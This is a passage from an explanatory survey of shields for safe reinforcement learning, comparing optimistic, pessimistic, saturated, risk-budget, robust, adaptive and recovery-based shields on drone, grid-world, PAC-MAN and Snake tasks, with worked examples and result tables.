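The pessimistic shield keeps the drone within the limit, but it also blocks some coin tosses that would stay within the limit if the drone flew safely afterwards. It allows the first shortcut only with a probability of up to about 0.12. If the drone takes the detour with certainty, the shield allows any choice on the second leg, because even the worst flying from there gives a crash probability of only 0.19.

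Heck and colleagues prove that each shield fully meets one of the two demands. The optimistic shield never changes a policy that respects the limit. Such a policy's total excess risk across all branches is at most ν − V_min(s₀), and a single run contributes only the part along its own path, so it can never exceed that bound. The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the limit. The safety along one path is at most the policy's total safety, so if one path provides enough, the policy must respect the limit.

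Each shield meets the other demand only weakly. The optimistic shield intervenes once the choices so far could not have come from any safe policy, and the pessimistic shield intervenes only while they could have come from some unsafe policy. These weak guarantees can be of little use. In the two valleys, the reckless drone is certain to crash under the optimistic shield. The pessimistic shield blocks both fatal routes, which lowers the crash probability to 0 even though the rule allows 0.5.

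### Deciding in advance where the risk may go

A more useful shield for the two valleys would permit the fatal route on the left and block it on the right, or the reverse. It could also permit the fatal route with a probability of up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, since the total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated: they are safe, but would become unsafe if they permitted any additional policy.

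Every MDP has at least one saturated shield, and every saturated shield permits everything the pessimistic shield does. There are usually many saturated shields, with a different one for each value of p. None is best, because each permits some policies that the others block. The strict rule and the model fully determine the best shield, but with a limit on risk, someone must also decide which risks the agent may take.

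Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, so they use the agent's behaviour to guide the construction. Their offline method starts with a classical shield, which permits only the safest actions in each state, and a log of histories and the choices the agent made after them. For each log entry in turn, a program provisionally adds the agent's choice to the permitted ones and computes the highest probability of failure that any agent could now reach under the shield. It keeps the addition if this probability is at most ν and discards it otherwise.

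For the two valleys, suppose that the log first records the fatal route on the left. Adding it raises the worst case to 0.5, so the program keeps it. Adding the fatal route on the right would then raise the worst case to 1, so the program rejects it. If the log had recorded the right valley first, the program would have kept the right route and rejected the left. A useless risk early in the log can therefore make the program reject a useful one later. Every intermediate shield is safe. Heck and colleagues also prove that, on the entries in the log, the finished shield makes the same decisions as some saturated shield.

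The online construction needs no log. It starts with the classical shield and runs the same procedure after each episode, using the choices the agent just proposed. So the shield blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on.

Updating the shield at every step would let a harmless choice pass at once, but Heck and colleagues show that it breaks the guarantee. If the storm blows the reckless drone into the left valley, the program allows the fatal route there because the worst case is still acceptable, and the drone crashes. If the storm blows it into the right valley, the same happens there. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but the drone crashes whichever way the wind blows. To guarantee the limit, the program has to choose before the storm which valley's fatal route to allow.

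### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a slippery corridor, a power management task and two drone delivery tasks, using models with 15 to about 87,000 states. Each task had a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. The table gives the results for the greedy agent on the smaller drone task with ν = 0.2.

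| Shield | Crash probability | Choices permitted | Checks per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | – | – |
| Classical | 0 | 20.7% | 2,700 | 2 MB |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.240 | 100% | 2,600 | 2 MB |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% | 1,800 | 4 MB |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 20.7% | 2,300 | 2 MB |
| Online | 0.160 | 53.8% | 700 | 432 MB |
| Offline | 0.200 | 65.6% | 1,600 | 229 MB |
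| Offline, without memory of the past | 0.054 | 23.9% | 1,200 | 194 MB |

The offline shield used all the risk the limit allowed and permitted about three times as many choices as the classical shield. The online shield did somewhat worse, but it needed no data in advance, and the measurement includes the period when it was still strict. The additive δ-shield and the optimistic shield had no effect here. With a limit of 0.01, the optimistic shield still let the same agent crash with probability 0.161. The pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the classical one on any task.

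The numbers for the optimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, so they miss later failures. In the power management task, the optimistic shield permitted everything the greedy agent did, yet its simulated risk was 0.165, compared with an exact risk of 0.479 for the unshielded agent. In the drone task, the cut-off makes hardly any difference, with corresponding figures of 0.242 and 0.240.

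A higher limit did not always give the drone much freedom. With ν = 0.05, the offline shield permitted only 25.9% of the greedy drone's choices. The timid drone crashes with probability 0.014 without any shield, so with ν = 0.2 an ideal shield would never block its choices. The offline shield still blocked about 15% of them, while the additive δ-shield blocked none. For the random drone, the offline shield permitted no more than the classical one, probably because an agent that acts at random seldom repeats a history exactly.

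A shield that uses only the current state can help with this, because what it learns from one history applies to every other history that ends in the same state. At ν = 0.2 it permitted 81% of the random drone's choices, compared with 72% for the offline shield with memory. But for the greedy drone, it was far stricter than the version with memory.

The constructed shields are slower because each check involves solving a small optimisation problem. If a shield permits two choices, it can also permit any random mixture of them, so each check must determine whether the agent's proposal is such a mixture. Even so, a check took less than 4 milliseconds on average in the slowest test, which had episodes of 200 steps. No shield in the main comparison added more than 500 MB of memory. In most cases, the offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data, though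 not for the greedy drone.

### Letting the agent divide the risk

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a shield that guarantees the limit and keeps the best safe policy available. This shield gets additional information from the agent, which is why the result doesn't contradict the impossibility proof.

They extend each state s with a risk budget q, the highest probability of failure that the agent may still incur from there. The budget at the start is ν. At every step the agent chooses its action, possibly at random, and also announces a budget for each state in which it might find itself next. The shield enforces two conditions:

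- The average of the announced budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current budget q.
- No state receives a budget below the lowest risk achievable there, V_min. A bad state therefore always costs a budget of 1.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose that, from any state, the probability of failing within n steps is at most the budget. The probability of failing within n + 1 steps is the weighted average of the probabilities of failing within n steps from each possible next state. By assumption, this average is at most the weighted average of the next states' budgets, which the first condition keeps at or below q. So the bound holds for any number of steps, and a run that starts with budget ν fails with probability at most ν.

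On the three-leg route with ν = 0.2, a drone that takes the first shortcut has a 0.1 probability of crashing there. The budget q₁ for the second leg must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9 × q₁ ≤ 0.2, so it is at most 0.111. The second shortcut would need a budget of 0.19, so the drone can take it with a probability of at most about 12%. A drone that takes the detour first keeps its full budget of 0.2 and can take the second shortcut.

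In the two valleys example, the drone must divide its budget of 0.5 between the valleys before the storm. To take the fatal route in the left valley, it declares a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right, or the reverse to take it in the right valley. Either division averages 0.5. The shield rejects the reckless drone because it would need a budget of 1 in both valleys, which averages 1.

The impossibility proof relied on two drones that gave the shield identical input in the left valley. With budgets, their inputs differ, because the drone that is reckless only on the left arrives there with a budget of 1, and the reckless drone can't have a budget of 1 in both valleys. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that the best safe policy remains available by having every safe policy announce its true probability of failure from each possible next state, which always satisfies both conditions.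 The impossibility theorem still holds for a shield that receives only the agent's history and its proposed choice.

This solution suits an agent that is still learning, because it can also learn how to divide its budget. It is less suitable for an already trained agent from another supplier, which has no output for budgets and may have no estimate of its own future risk. Adding budgets to the states and actions also gives the agent more to learn during training, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn may slow learning.

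Value iteration from 0 approaches V_min from below, so a program that stops early underestimates it. The agent could then assign a state a budget that no behaviour from that state can meet. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, a variant that also computes an upper bound. As this bound approaches V_min, the reward of the best policy under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

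The experiments covered a data-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of PAC-MAN, with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all of them. The safety model for PAC-MAN had more than 100,000 states even though it left out the coins, which affect only the reward.

Both this method and the shields of Heck and colleagues require the true probabilities of everything that matters for safety. Two 2026 papers, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with probabilities that a program has to learn.

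*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses risk budgets without a model. Its limit applies to the expected total cost of a run, which the agent estimates from experience. When a proposal would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in just enough of the action that looks safest to bring the expected cost back within the budget.

In the paper's example, one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the other has zero reward and zero cost, and the limit on average cost is 0.5. The best safe policy chooses each action half the time. A classical shield would never permit the costly action, and neither would a method that caps the cost of each run at 0.5. If the agent always proposes the costly action, ProSh substitutes the zero-cost action half the time, which produces the best safe policy. But without a model, the guarantee depends on how accurate the cost estimate is, and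 the proof that ProSh still allows the best safe policy covers only environments without randomness.

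## What does a shield do to learning?

An agent learns from the actions it takes and the rewards that follow, and a shield changes which actions it takes. This can speed up or slow down training, and the agent may learn a policy that is safe only while the shield is running.

### One training step behind a pre-shield

Take the agent on dry tile D of the lava board, where a step east leads onto the slippery tile. Suppose it uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target

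r + 0.95 × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ and 0.95 is the discount for delay.

A pre-shield removes east from the agent's list of actions on D, which is called action masking. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the mask must also apply inside the target, so that the maximum covers only the permitted actions. The agent never goes east from D, so a table of estimates keeps its initial value for that action. If that value is 1 and the best permitted action is worth 0.6, an unmasked target values arriving on D at 0.95 instead of 0.57, and more training never corrects the error.

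Some algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating their value. For these, the mask sets the probabilities of blocked actions to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In both cases the agent executes the action it chose, so it records the action it actually took.

### One training step behind a post-shield

Now suppose the agent proposes east and a post-shield makes it go north instead. The agent receives no reward for the move and arrives on a tile whose best action is worth 0.8, so the target is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The designer must decide which action to credit. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four updates, shown here with a penalty of 1.

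| Update | Estimate for east (proposed) | Estimate for north (executed) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | moves towards 0.76 | unchanged |
| Credit the proposed action, less a penalty | moves towards −0.24 | unchanged |
| Credit the executed action | unchanged | moves towards 0.76 |
| Penalise the proposed action and credit the executed one | moves towards −0.24 | moves towards 0.76 |

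Crediting the proposed action teaches the agent that east is as good as north, which is true as long as the shield is there. Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe proposals can then become part of the agent's best policy. Crediting the executed action gives the agent correct information about north and none about east, so if its estimate for east started out high, it will keep proposing east. Adding a penalty teaches it to avoid proposing actions that the shield overrides, without it ever sliding into lava. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so they keep the shield on after training with either method.

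An agent that submits a ranked list of actions can learn more from each step. If it lists three actions and all of them are unsafe, it can update its estimates for those three and for the one the shield executed instead.

The best update also depends on the algorithm. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that another policy chose, so it can readily credit the executed action. On-policy algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) assume that the agent's current policy chose the actions, and Krasowski and colleagues expect them to do better when they credit the proposed action.

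They tested the updates on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in place, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Penalising the proposed action led to the fewest overrides and the highest reward, which was above the average for unshielded agents. Crediting the executed action, with or without the penalty, seemed to help only when the shield substituted the closest permitted action. When the shield drew a permitted action at random, both of these updates lowered the reward.

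### When the agent still finds the best permitted policy

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent's learning can still converge under a shield. They combine the shield and the environment into a single MDP, where proposing east on D is another way of going north. Any algorithm that converges to the best policy in ordinary MDPs therefore converges to the best policy that the shield permits.

The proof has two conditions. First, the agent must see the shield's state as well as its own, unless one determines the other. On the bomb grid, for example, the shield counts consecutive steps on a bomb. An agent that sees only its tile could not tell why "stay" sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Second, the shield must choose substitute actions by a fixed rule. The proof therefore doesn't cover a shield that changes during training, like the online construction of Heck and colleagues, until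 it stops changing.

Penalties for overrides change the rewards in the merged MDP but not the best behaviour, because the agent can avoid every penalty by proposing only permitted actions. With limited training, however, the agent may not learn that behaviour. On a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues found that only an agent that proposed ranked lists of three actions and received no penalties learned the optimal path. Agents that received penalties or proposed one action at a time learned a worse one.

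The proof also does not provide a convergence guarantee for algorithms that lack one without a shield. For example, deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network, have no general convergence guarantee.

### A learner that does not know about its overrides

Policy-gradient algorithms, such as PPO, adjust the policy directly. A neural network scores each action, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The algorithm raises the scores of actions that led to high returns, by amounts that depend on how likely the policy was to choose them.

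*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a mismatch that arises when a shield rejects an agent's proposed actions until the agent proposes a permitted one. The agent's actions follow the shielded policy, but its updates treat them as if they came from its own policy.

A shield can leave an agent usually taking the worse of its remaining actions. Suppose the agent's own policy proposes east with probability 0.8, south with 0.18 and north with 0.02, and the shield blocks east. The agent then goes south with probability 0.9 and north with probability 0.1. Going south earns 0.9 and going north earns 1, so the average return is 0.91, compared with 1 if the agent always went north.

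| Action | Agent's own policy | Shielded policy | Change in score, mismatched update | Change in score, correct update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.80 | 0 | −0.728 | 0 |
| South | 0.18 | 0.90 | +0.646 | −0.009 |
| North | 0.02 | 0.10 | +0.082 | +0.009 |

The changes are averages, before multiplying by the learning rate. North is the better action, but the mismatched update raises south's score almost eight times as much as north's. The two updates become the same once the agent stops proposing east, but by then it may hardly ever go north.

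Many algorithms, including PPO, subtract an estimate of the average return before they update. If the estimate were exact, the mismatched update would equal the correct one on average, so the harm from the mismatch depends on how accurate the estimate is.

Yang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict on each action with a probability that the action is safe. If π(a) is the probability with which the agent's own policy chooses action a, the shielded policy is

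π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / P(safe),

where P(safe) is the average safety of the agent's own policy in the current state. In their driving example, a car detects an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the agent wants to accelerate with probability 0.5 and all its other options are completely safe, P(safe) is 0.64 and the shield cuts the probability of accelerating to about 0.22.

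The formula is differentiable, so the algorithm can compute how each score affects the shielded probabilities and make the correct update. But the car may still accelerate. The shielded policy is only guaranteed to be at least as safe as the original in every state, according to the safety model, which is a much weaker guarantee than a classical shield gives. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training objective that penalises the remaining danger. They state that with perfect safety information the method converges to an optimal policy, but the theorem they rely on generally guarantees a neural network only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

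They tested the method on a star-collecting game with fires, a PAC-MAN variant and a car race, each in two versions. They trained all the agents with PPO, using five seeds and 600,000 steps per run. The table averages their results, normalised separately for each game, over the six versions.

| Agent | Violations during training | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Rejecting shield, perfect sensors | 0.58 | 0.60 |
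| Differentiable shield without the danger penalty, perfect sensors | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Differentiable shield with the danger penalty, perfect sensors | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Rejecting shield, noisy sensors | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Differentiable shield with the danger penalty, noisy sensors | 0.33 | 0.68 |

Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the mismatch, and it suggests that correcting the mismatch improves both safety and return. Adding the danger penalty improves safety further but lowers return.

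A classical shield with a complete safety model would have prevented all violations, but none of these shields is of that kind. The shield for the car race accounted for where the grass was but not for the car's momentum. Even with perfect sensors, the car left the track more often with the rejecting shield than with no shield. In the PAC-MAN variant, looking three steps ahead instead of one cut violations from 0.82 to 0.57, but at four steps, a single evaluation of the safety model took 27 seconds.

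### Where shields speed up training

In most of the early experiments, agents with shields learned faster. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to drive a car around a block. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. On the water tank, both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

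In PAC-MAN, the δ-shield, which compares each action's risk with the lowest one available, greatly raised scores over 300 training games. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the average score from −360 to 535 and the win rate from 4% to 84%. The unshielded agent used the same learning algorithm and lost 500 points whenever a ghost caught it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shield raised the score from −129 to 340, but neither agent won a game. The shield's ten-step horizon was too short to keep the ghosts from encircling the agent.

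A shield often speeds up learning because the agent survives long enough to find the reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) studied six tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and rarely receives a reward. In one, the agent must find the exit of a maze full of traps. An agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it cannot crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps, so even an untrained agent regularly collects the reward.

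The shield barely helped on another task, in which the agent must escape from a faster robot. It mostly blocked actions with a very low probability of collision, and the agent usually had an equally good alternative. The shield kept the agent away from the robot but didn't guide it to the door, so an agent moving at random still escaped only 8% of the time with a shield, compared with about 1% without one.

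A shield can also be too strict. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested shields in a two-player version of *Snake*, where each snake tries to eat its own apples before the other finishes. Every shielded agent earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. But a shield that blocked any action with a collision risk above 0.01 kept the agent away from slightly risky apples, and the opponent sometimes finished first. Raising the threshold to 0.5 led to slightly higher rewards.

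Action masking did worse on average on the quadrotor than replacing unsafe actions with random permitted ones. The quadrotor's actions are continuous, and Krasowski and colleagues' mask keeps only a box of actions around the centre of the full range. This can exclude many safe actions, so the result is weak evidence about masks for short lists of actions.

Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 experiments show that it has become easy to add a shield to standard learning software. Their shield-building program, Tempest, now has a Python library that supplies action masks, and their collection of grid worlds, MiniGridSafe, generates the safety model automatically. They trained the shielded agents with MaskablePPO, a version of PPO that accepts masks, and the unshielded agents with ordinary PPO. Both kinds of agent received the same rewards, and the results are averages over five runs.

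On the slippery board, risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both led to high rewards early in training, with only a few slides into lava. The shield made a larger difference on the board with an adversary, where the threshold was zero. Agents on that board earned 1 for reaching the goal, and lost 1 if caught and 0.01 with every step. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to evade the adversary and its reward stayed low. These conditions are ideal for a shield because the model matches the game exactly and the boards are small.

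### Does the agent come to depend on its shield?

One objection to shielding is that an agent that never experiences danger never learns to avoid it. The *Snake* experiments provide good evidence for this. Four agents trained for 270,000 steps with rewards that encouraged them to cut off the opponent, a risky tactic. Two of them lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

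| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalties | 741 | 925 |

When the agents played without a shield, the one that had also trained without one won by far the most games. Penalties closed less than half of the gap. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests this may be because the penalties apply to moves that could lead to a collision later, which may make it harder for the agent to connect them with the actual danger.

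All four agents played about equally well with a shield, whether or not they had trained with one. The shield did prevent collisions during training.

The simplest reply to the objection is to keep the shield in place after training, as Alshiekh and colleagues and the *Snake* paper both recommend. Agents trained without a shield can also make fatal mistakes, so keeping one in place makes sense for them too. But the agent is still exposed if the shield itself fails, for instance because of a broken sensor. Penalizing the agent when the shield overrides it offers some protection. In *Snake*, these penalties made the agent better at playing without the shield, and on the quadrotor they reduced how often the shield intervened.

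Another option is to remove the shield while the agent is still learning. Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes and averaged the number of violations over their six tasks. Agents that never had a shield committed 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards. When they switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the numbers fell to 1,867 and 502. When they applied the shield with a probability that fell gradually to zero, the agents committed 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards.

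This is compatible with the *Snake* results, where agents playing without a shield did worse if they had trained with one. The *Snake* agents lost their shield only after they had stopped learning, while those of Carr and colleagues could still learn from the dangers they met without it. The unshielded *Snake* agent also learned to play well, but on Carr and colleagues' tasks unshielded agents often failed to find the reward at all, so training with a shield first gave them a useful start.

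Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is overly cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. Their method of removing it gradually still left some violations, so the shield has to stay in settings where a single violation would be a disaster.

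## What if the shield's model is wrong, incomplete or out of date?

A shield's guarantee is proved for its model, so it holds in the real world only as far as the model is right. On the lava board, the agent slides off the tilted tile with probability 0.1. Suppose a designer who doesn't know this probability tries the tile 20 times, sees one slide and writes 0.05 into the model. If the limit on risk is 0.05, the shield permits the crossing, and the agent lands in the lava twice as often as the limit allows. An underestimate like this is not unusual, since 20 trials produce at most one slide 39% of the time when the true probability is 0.1.

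Small errors also add up along a run. Suppose a route crosses 100 slippery tiles, each with a slide probability of 0.002, but the model uses 0.001. The total risk of a slide is 9.5% according to the model, just within a limit of 10%, but the true risk is 18%.

Errors of this kind do no harm under a strict rule, because the safety game ignores probabilities. But the shield can still fail if its model leaves out a possible outcome. The water tank's shield lets the valve open at 93 litres because inflow in its model never exceeds 2 litres per second. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second, the total could reach 102 litres after three seconds, which is more than the tank can hold.

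### Intervals instead of single estimates

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimated probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. It uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which follow directly from the binomial distribution. For the tilted tile, with a limit of 0.15 and one slide in every ten trials, they look like this:

| Trials | Slides | 95% interval for the slide probability | Crossing permitted? |
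|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.2% to 31.7% | No |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | No |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2% to 12.0% | Yes |

The estimate is 10% in every row, but the shield permits the crossing only when the top of the interval is below the limit.

An MDP with such sets of possible probabilities is called a robust MDP. To compute the risks, a program treats it as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks the probabilities from the intervals. The lowest risk the agent can guarantee from state s is

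V(s) = the minimum, over all actions, of the maximum, over all allowed probabilities p, of Σ p(s′) × V(s′).

Suppose a move leads to lava with probability 0.05 to 0.15, to a risky tile (risk 0.5) with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and to dry ground with probability 0.6 to 0.8. The adversary first gives lava its maximum of 0.15. Dry ground must get at least 0.6, which leaves 0.25 for the risky tile. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.275.

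The shield then uses the same risk budgets as Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall's shield for known probabilities, except that the average of the announced budgets must stay within the current budget even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. The shield permits exactly the policies that meet the limit for all probabilities in the intervals.

The adversary may pick different probabilities on each visit to a state, so the guarantee also covers an environment that changes over time, provided its probabilities stay inside the intervals. If the intervals were estimated from a thousand trials in summer, the guarantee no longer applies when ice on the tile in winter pushes the probabilities outside them.

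### What the confidence level means

All the intervals have to be right at once. If each of 1,000 transitions has its own interval and the designer wants 95% confidence overall, each interval needs 99.995% confidence. The interval for the tilted tile, based on 1,000 trials, then widens from 8–12% to roughly 7–15%.

The confidence level is separate from the limit on risk and can matter more. With 95% confidence and a limit of 1%, the model may be wrong in 5% of cases, where the theorem puts no bound on the risk. The overall probability of a violation could then be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. This figure is pessimistic, because a slightly wrong interval rarely makes failure certain. But a designer who wants an overall risk of 1% needs a confidence level well above 99%.

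The shield also has to account for transitions that never occurred in the data. After 1,000 trials without a slide, the 95% interval for the probability of a slide still reaches about 0.4%, and the same holds for every other state on the board that the move never led to. Without further knowledge, the shield would have to assume that any move might end in lava. *Robust Shielding* describes two kinds of knowledge that can rule out such transitions. The designer may know which transitions are possible, or may know a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If that minimum is 0.05 and the lower bounds for the observed outcomes add up to more than 0.95, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome.

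The experiments covered two versions each of a data-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and PAC-MAN, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. The robust shields met the safety requirement wherever the program could build them. With few samples it sometimes couldn't, because the worst-case risk exceeded the limit from the start. As the samples grew, the rewards under the robust shields approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. A shield built from point estimates often broke the limit with small and moderate samples, even though its agents earned high rewards. Each safety figure comes from only 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three random seeds, which is enough to reveal large violations but not to confirm a very small risk.

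These samples came from a simulator in which every action could be tried in every state, including those next to the lava. Collecting such data safely for a drone would require a good flight simulator, not just the drone itself.

### Learning the probabilities during training

Brorholt and Galesloot do without such a simulator. Their agent starts every episode from the initial state, and the only data come from its own training. The possible transitions are known, but their probabilities must be estimated. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its estimates and computes a new shield.

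By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those within one percentage point of the safest. Like the δ-shield, it doesn't account for past risks, so even with perfect estimates it would not guarantee a limit on risk over the whole run.

A shield can apply its limit to either end of an action's risk interval. If the risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and permits it.

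A robust shield can't distinguish an untested action from one that has proved dangerous, so it may block the untested action indefinitely. If it blocks an action because the action's interval is wide, the agent never tries that action, the interval never narrows and the action stays blocked. Brorholt and Galesloot get around this by letting the agent explore outside the shield. On 5% of steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. In two of their five environments, agents that had to explore inside the shield missed more promising routes.

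Because of this exploration, the method can't guarantee safety during training, although it prevented many violations. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk at every step. Without a shield, the agent's final policy was unsafe in 40% of episodes, while the adaptive shield led the agent to the safe road. In another environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The final policy crashed in 99% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive shield. The crash rate was similar with a shield that knew the true probabilities, but the agent with that shield earned more than twice as much reward.

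Robust shields were not always the safer choice. In an aircraft collision task, the default robust shield produced policies that were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the intervals for that route were narrow and it looked safer than the alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even when a safer, unexplored route may have existed.

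Frequent updates also weaken statistical guarantees. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses data to estimate a set of states in which an agent can remain for a given number of steps with high probability. It assumes that the transition probabilities are a linear function of known features, so data from one state can inform the estimates for others. For any set chosen in advance, the program makes a cautious estimate with a stated confidence. But if it uses the same data to search for a set and then to certify it, the search tends to favour sets that look safe by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore present their continuously updated shield as a practical template that needs separate certification.

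The chance of having used a wrong model grows each time a program replaces its shield, even if it uses fresh data every time. After 20 replacements, each with 95% confidence and independent errors, the chance that at least one shield rested on a wrong model is 64%.

### When nobody has written down the states

The methods so far all start from a list of states or features. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier approach that builds the list from the agent's experience. A program stores every sequence of actions and observations in a tree. It then uses a variant of the RPNI algorithm to merge branches after which the system has responded in the same way. The merged tree is a finite automaton, and the program solves the usual safety game on it.

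Merging lets the shield generalise. Suppose a robot can reach the same corner by going north and then east, or east and then north. If the system has responded the same way after both routes, the program merges them. When the robot later takes the first route, goes east from the corner and hits a wall, the shield also blocks going east after the second route, even though the robot has never tried that.

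Early in training, two branches may look alike only because the robot has hardly explored either of them. The standard algorithm merges branches unless it finds a contradiction, so it would merge such branches and make the shield block many harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two branches only if the branches share a long enough continuation.

Waga and colleagues also treat an action as safe if the agent has never tried it and no merged branch contains evidence against it. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields follow the opposite principle, since their model must include everything the environment can do. Treating untried actions as safe lets the agent explore, but a violation usually has to occur before the shield can prevent similar ones. The shield guarantees safety only once the learned automaton covers the real system's behaviour. Waga and colleagues show that this happens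 in the limit if the agent eventually tries all available actions and the episodes are long enough. They also assume that the system is deterministic once the agent and the environment have chosen their actions.

In tests on seven tasks, with 30 training runs each, the shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in every task. In a car race, it reduced them by about 77%. In a small grid with a second robot that moved at random, it reduced them only from 6,996 to 5,623. In that grid, the finished controllers trained with the shield avoided violations in 73% of episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without it, probably because the generalisations also blocked useful exploration. The method increased computing time by up to two and a half hours.

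### Keeping a way back to safety

A full list of states may not be feasible for a machine with continuous movements and partly unknown dynamics. A recovery-based shield doesn't need one. It permits an action if a backup policy could still bring the machine back to safety afterwards, so it only has to predict what would happen if the machine took that action and the backup policy then took over.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and a region that the machine never leaves while this controller is running. The agent starts inside the region but may leave it. Before each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took its action and the backup controller then ran for a fixed number of steps. If the predicted path avoids all danger and ends in the region, the shield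 allows the agent's action; otherwise, the backup controller acts instead.

The predictions come from Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits functions to data and gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is large where there are few data. Suppose a car is approaching a wall and the agent chooses to accelerate. The model predicts that after accelerating and then braking, the car would stop 12 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the allowed error probability is 0.00001 per step, the shield needs a margin of 4.26 standard deviations, so it permits the acceleration only if there are at least 14.1 metres of free road. With more data, the standard deviation might fall to 0.1 metres, and 12.4 metres would be enough.

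The error probabilities of the steps add up, so with 0.0001 per step and 1,000 steps, the bound on the risk of the whole run is 0.1. This bound holds only with a certain confidence, because the Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates may be wrong. The proof also assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the predicted positions follow a normal distribution closely enough. Goodall tested the normality assumption in experiments and found that it broadly held in most of the environments.

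In all ten test tasks, the shielded agents had a measured safety probability of 1 at the end of training. Early in training, when the models were still inaccurate, the agents committed some violations. This is a serious weakness for a real machine, which an early violation could destroy.

The test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, shows how much depends on the backup controller. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright and earned the full bonus for doing so, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall built the backup controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics, so the method still requires someone to understand the machine fairly well near its resting position.

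### Learning the backup policy as well

In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent learns two policies during training, one to earn reward and a backup to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. The shield permits an action at step t if the risk of breaking the rule by taking it and then following the backup policy is below a small limit εₜ. The rule can be any regular safety property, meaning one whose violations a finite automaton can recognise. In *Seaquest*, for example, the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

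The guarantee depends on how the shield obtains the risk:

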